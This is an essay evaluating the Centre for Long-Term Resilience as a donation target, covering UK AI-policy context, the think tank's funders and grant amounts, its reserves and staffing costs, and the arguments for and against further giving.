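Mowshowitz's worry about the new government looks weaker than it did a year ago. Labour kept the resilience agenda going and published a Resilience Action Plan with a foreword by the Cabinet Office minister Pat McFadden. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that humans must always keep control of AI systems and that countries urgently needed to agree on this. He wants to use Britain's presidency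 of the G20 in 2027 to win support for a "Manchester Compact", which, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Loss of control was already one of CLTR's main subjects, and it was running its Loss of Control Observatory by then. As with Bletchley, though, no public evidence connects Burnham's remarks with CLTR's advice.

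Interest among senior figures has not produced agreement lower down in government. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to settle how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover. The government has also paused its project on long-term trends, and the British Foreign Policy Group's Wilton Park paper, *Strengthening national resilience*, concluded that government is "not yet configured to deliver long-term resilience". An undecided department may be unusually open to outside experts who can draft workable proposals, but it may also take their help for years and never legislate.

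Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the government would seek common international safeguards before introducing a dedicated AI law. Mowshowitz doubted that policy made in London would have much effect elsewhere. Under the government's plan, a British law could also be delayed if other governments don't follow Britain's lead.

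## Who pays for CLTR and whether it needs more

Mowshowitz's one reservation about CLTR in his 2024 guide was that it needed a lot of money. He did not mention that Open Philanthropy had given CLTR the largest grant in CLTR's public record. CLTR announced the grant on 10 October 2024, about seven weeks before the guide came out, in a post that Longterm Wiki has copied.

### Where the money has come from

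Open Philanthropy made its three-year grant of £4 million in August 2024. The grant was for general support, so CLTR can spend it on any of its work. The offer to match other donors' gifts pound for pound covers up to £3 million.

CLTR's other main backer is Jaan Tallinn, whose money reaches it mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF reported the amounts for recent years in Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), its 2024 announcement, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Longview (2024), which advises wealthy donors, reported a smaller grant from its Emerging Challenges Fund, which is open to any donor.

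The earlier figures are second-hand. According to the EA Forum, SFF had given CLTR more than $2.8 million by June 2022. The Forum also lists $100,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund and, citing CLTR's 2022 annual report, more than £1 million from a private foundation. The figure for early 2021 is the least certain. It comes from Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Alpenglow Group Limited*, and the site's automatic check matched the recipient but not the amount.

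| Date | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | Tallinn, through SFF | $1,013,000 (unconfirmed) |
| Up to June 2022 | SFF, all rounds so far | Over $2.8 million, presumably including the sum above |
| 2021 | EA Infrastructure Fund | $100,000 |
| In CLTR's 2022 report | A private foundation | Over £1 million |
| Second half of 2023 | Tallinn, through SFF | $577,000 |
| Second half of 2023 | Tallinn, through Lightspeed Grants | $226,500 |
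| Second half of 2023 | Future of Life Institute | $769,000 |
| August 2024 | Open Philanthropy | £4 million ($5,119,246) over three years, plus up to £3 million in matching |
| 2024 | Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund | $150,000 |
| Second half of 2024 | Tallinn, through SFF | $1,083,000 |
| 2025 | Tallinn, through SFF | $565,000, of which $38,000 depended on matching gifts |

In the 2023 round, SFF gave CLTR a $577,000 speculation grant before the recommenders had finished. They then recommended only $60,000 of Tallinn's money, and under SFF's rules the larger early payment replaced that sum. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that Tallinn helped to found, was a second funder in the round, and Lightspeed Grants was a separate programme alongside it. If CLTR received all three sums in full, the round brought it about $1.57 million.

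None of these funders is a government or company. Donors can check for others in CLTR's annual reports, which name its funders. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to announce its recommendations through the autumn and expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all applicants.

### Cash, staff and costs

At the end of November 2024 CLTR had £3.84 million in the bank, £1.08 million more than a year earlier, according to its Companies House accounts. Its staff had grown from eight to fifteen. Its net assets were only £272 because it recorded liabilities of £3.93 million, almost exactly as much as its assets. It most likely counts a grant as a liability until it has done the work the grant pays for. If so, the low figure reflects how CLTR accounts for grants, not financial trouble.

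The figures do not include turnover or spending, so a donor has to estimate what CLTR costs to run. CLTR's June 2026 job advert, *Strategic Partnerships and Philanthropy Manager*, offered £65,000 to £75,000 a year plus a pension, health insurance and £8,000 in annual allowances for wellbeing and training. If the average employee costs £100,000 including taxes and office space, 15 people would cost £1.5 million a year. The cash in the bank would then last about two and a half years, or about eighteen months with 25 people. Open Philanthropy's grant, at £1.33 million a year, would cover almost nine-tenths of the cost of 15 people. The cash and the grant can't simply be added together, because the bank balance may already have included the grant's first instalment.

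So CLTR was probably not short of money when Mowshowitz recommended it. His "high" rating for funding needed can still be right, because an organisation with money in the bank may have good uses for more. But readers could have wrongly taken "needs a lot of money" to mean that CLTR was struggling. The following year's accounts, which were due by 31 August 2026, would be more useful to anyone deciding now.

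### What the 2024 SFF grant reveals

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $1,083,000 for CLTR in 2024, the third-largest recommendation it listed that year, after those for the Center for AI Safety and its sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. SFF published the contribution of each track and of the synthetic mean, the average of everyone's scores.

| Source of the recommendation | For CLTR | Total for all applicants | CLTR's share |
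|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $1,037,000 | $11.78 million | 8.8% |
| Freedom Track | $8,000 | $3.29 million | 0.2% |
| Fairness Track | $10,000 | $2.26 million | 0.4% |
| Synthetic mean | $28,000 | $1.69 million | 1.7% |

Mowshowitz shared the Freedom Track with Nell Watson and a third, anonymous person, so the $8,000 recommendation was not his alone. The Freedom Track also had far less to give away. If it had given CLTR the same share of its budget as the Main Track did, it would have recommended about $290,000. Its smaller budget therefore explains nearly three-quarters of the gap between the two tracks' recommendations, leaving about $280,000 unexplained.

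The rest may be due to the order in which money arrives. In its 2023 announcement, the Survival and Flourishing Fund described an algorithm that lets recommenders take turns allocating money. Suppose a Freedom recommender thought CLTR should have $1 million and saw little use in anything beyond that. If the Main Track had already supplied the million, the recommender would give the Freedom money to other organizations, and CLTR would get almost nothing from someone who thought highly of it. SFF doesn't spell out how the 2024 software handled money from other tracks, so this is only a possible explanation.

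The Freedom Track's recommendations are not a reliable guide to Mowshowitz's opinions. He had high confidence in The Future Society and Safer AI, but the track recommended nothing for either. It recommended $19,000, out of a total of $1,146,000, for the Center for AI Safety, which he also graded high. Yet it recommended $113,000 for IAPS, which he graded the same as CLTR.

The Main Track's million is also weaker evidence of wide support than it looks. SFF designed the S-process to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited to fund, and warns that the results do not represent the group's "average" opinion. One or two of the Main Track's six recommenders could have accounted for most of CLTR's grant. The synthetic mean, which is the closest measure of average opinion, was $28,000 for CLTR in 2024 and zero in 2025. The recommenders may well have agreed that CLTR did good work,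 as Mowshowitz reported, but disagreed about whether it should get more money.

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $34.33 million in total, up from $19.01 million, while CLTR's grant fell by almost half and its share of the total dropped from 5.7 per cent to 1.6 per cent. The Open Philanthropy grant is an obvious explanation, since it made further funding less urgent. But competition had also grown, and none of the Main Track recommenders SFF named in 2025 had been on its 2024 list, though one of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had written the 2022 resilience paper with Toby Ord and CLTR's chief executive.

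### The case against giving more

The simplest objection to donating more to CLTR is that large funders already meet its needs, as Mowshowitz expects them to do for any obviously good opportunity. Open Philanthropy, SFF, Longview and Founders Pledge have all looked at CLTR, and an ordinary donor is unlikely to know something about it that they missed.

A gift may also change what the large funders do. In 2023 SFF waited for Lightspeed's decisions before making its own, so that it wouldn't overfund anyone who had applied to both. It aimed at a total for each applicant and counted Lightspeed's money towards it. Suppose SFF wants CLTR to have $1 million and learns that a private donor has already given $100,000. If it treats that gift the same way, it will recommend $900,000 for CLTR and put the other $100,000 towards its next choice. CLTR will end up with the same total, and the donor will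 in effect have funded the other applicant. Some donors would be happy with that, but not one who chose CLTR because they believe in British AI policy.

This objection is weaker for small gifts, which SFF may never hear about. It is strongest for someone giving hundreds of thousands of dollars shortly before a funding round, and Mowshowitz does advise anyone whose gift is large relative to an organisation's needs to check with the organisation first.

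Small donors who give directly to CLTR cannot use Gift Aid, the British scheme that adds 25p to each pound a taxpayer gives to charity, because CLTR is a non-profit company and not a registered charity. A British taxpayer's £1,000 gift is worth £1,250 to an eligible charity, but £1,000, less PayPal's fees, to CLTR if made through its own donation page. To match the eligible charity, CLTR would have to do a quarter more good with each pound it receives.

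### The case for giving more

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) provides evidence on the other side. It lists the results of simulations in which SFF's recommenders had another $5 million or $10 million to allocate after the 2024 round. Founders Pledge, Inc., which receives SFF's money for CLTR, was allocated $180,000 in the smaller simulation and $370,000 in the larger one. Each sum was among the seven largest on a list of more than fifty lines. Many well-regarded groups, including The Future Society and the Foundation for American Innovation, received money only in the $10 million simulation.

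The recommenders, weighted by how much Tallinn trusted them, therefore still saw a use for more money at CLTR after recommending over $1 million. But CLTR's share of the extra money was under 4 per cent, compared with 5.7 per cent of the money SFF actually recommended, so its case had weakened somewhat as its funding rose.

CLTR would most likely use extra money to grow. Founders Pledge reported in 2023 that CLTR planned to have fifteen people by 2025, and it reached that number by the end of November 2024. That plan can no longer justify new donations, so a donor needs to know what CLTR would do next. The 2026 advert describes CLTR as a "growing organisation" with its own fundraising unit, and most of the jobs it advertised that year were support roles. Those hires might free its policy staff to spend more time with officials, but they might also be the overheads Mowshowitz had in mind when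 he worried about its size. In 2024 he noticed that every applicant seemed eager to double its headcount, and CLTR had nearly done so within a year.

His warning against thinking only about the next dollar also favours CLTR. It has built up reserves and secured its core work, and a donor who looks only for urgent gaps would penalise it for managing its money well. He also advises giving CLTR credit for past work, but that requires judging what it has achieved, and most of the public evidence on that comes from CLTR itself. His advice therefore suits a donor who already trusts CLTR's record much better than one who hopes to decide from the funding figures.

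Open Philanthropy's £1-for-£1 match doubles the value of a gift only if the gift releases money that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have kept or spent less well. If other donors were going to use up the £3 million anyway, a new gift releases no extra money. SFF's 2024 and 2025 grants and Longview's grant total roughly £1.4 million. If Open Philanthropy counted them towards the match, CLTR's usual backers had used nearly half of it before any new donor gave. SFF's own matching pledge of $38,000 expired on 30 September 2026. Before relying on any multiplier, a donor should ask CLTR how much of Open Philanthropy's match is left.

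### Dependence on two funders

The grants in the table total about $8.5 million between the second half of 2023 and 2025. Open Philanthropy supplied 60 per cent and Tallinn 29 per cent. Any matching payments would raise Open Philanthropy's share. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, also lists Open Philanthropy's grant on its website, so the money from CLTR's two largest sources comes from very few people.

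Relying this heavily on a large funder puts CLTR's budget at risk, because the funder can leave for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. In his entry on Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, Mowshowitz writes that Open Philanthropy would not fund Lightcone even though its own recommenders had found Lightcone highly effective. If Open Philanthropy stopped funding CLTR, CLTR would have to replace £1.33 million a year, enough to employ about thirteen people at £100,000 each.

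It also affects how officials and critics see CLTR's advice. Before they give, donors must accept in writing that they will have no influence over the outcomes of CLTR's work. Few think tanks can offer much more than that, and it should stop a donor from dictating a report's conclusions, though staff can still guess what a funder would like to see. The manager in the 2026 advert was to track each funder's priorities and renewal dates and turn what funders "care about" into proposals, as any fundraiser does. But when two funders supply nearly nine-tenths of the known money, their interests can affect which projects CLTR starts, even if they never influence its findings.

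Longview chose CLTR for a fund aimed at groups that would benefit from having many donors. Longview argued that the European organisations it was supporting needed varied funding to remain "credibly independent from any single interest group", and the same reasoning fits a think tank that advises ministers. However, Longview is not entirely separate from CLTR's other backers, since SFF recommended $522,000 of Tallinn's money for Longview's general support in 2024.

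Other donors would have had to give about $1.6 million more over the same period to bring the combined share of Open Philanthropy and Tallinn down from 89 per cent to 75 per cent. The match makes this harder, because Open Philanthropy adds a pound for each new pound that others give. If other donors had given the full £3 million, Open Philanthropy would have added £3 million to its original £4 million and supplied 70 per cent of the £10 million total. A gift of a few hundred pounds may show officials that CLTR has ordinary supporters, but it can't noticeably reduce CLTR's dependence on Open Philanthropy and Tallinn.

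Open Philanthropy's three-year grant to CLTR ends around August 2027. CLTR may renew it easily, in which case the objections to a further donation will be much the same as in 2024. If the renewal is smaller or doesn't come, CLTR will need other donors to keep its current staff, and a donation in 2027 could do considerably more than the same donation would have done when Mowshowitz first recommended CLTR.
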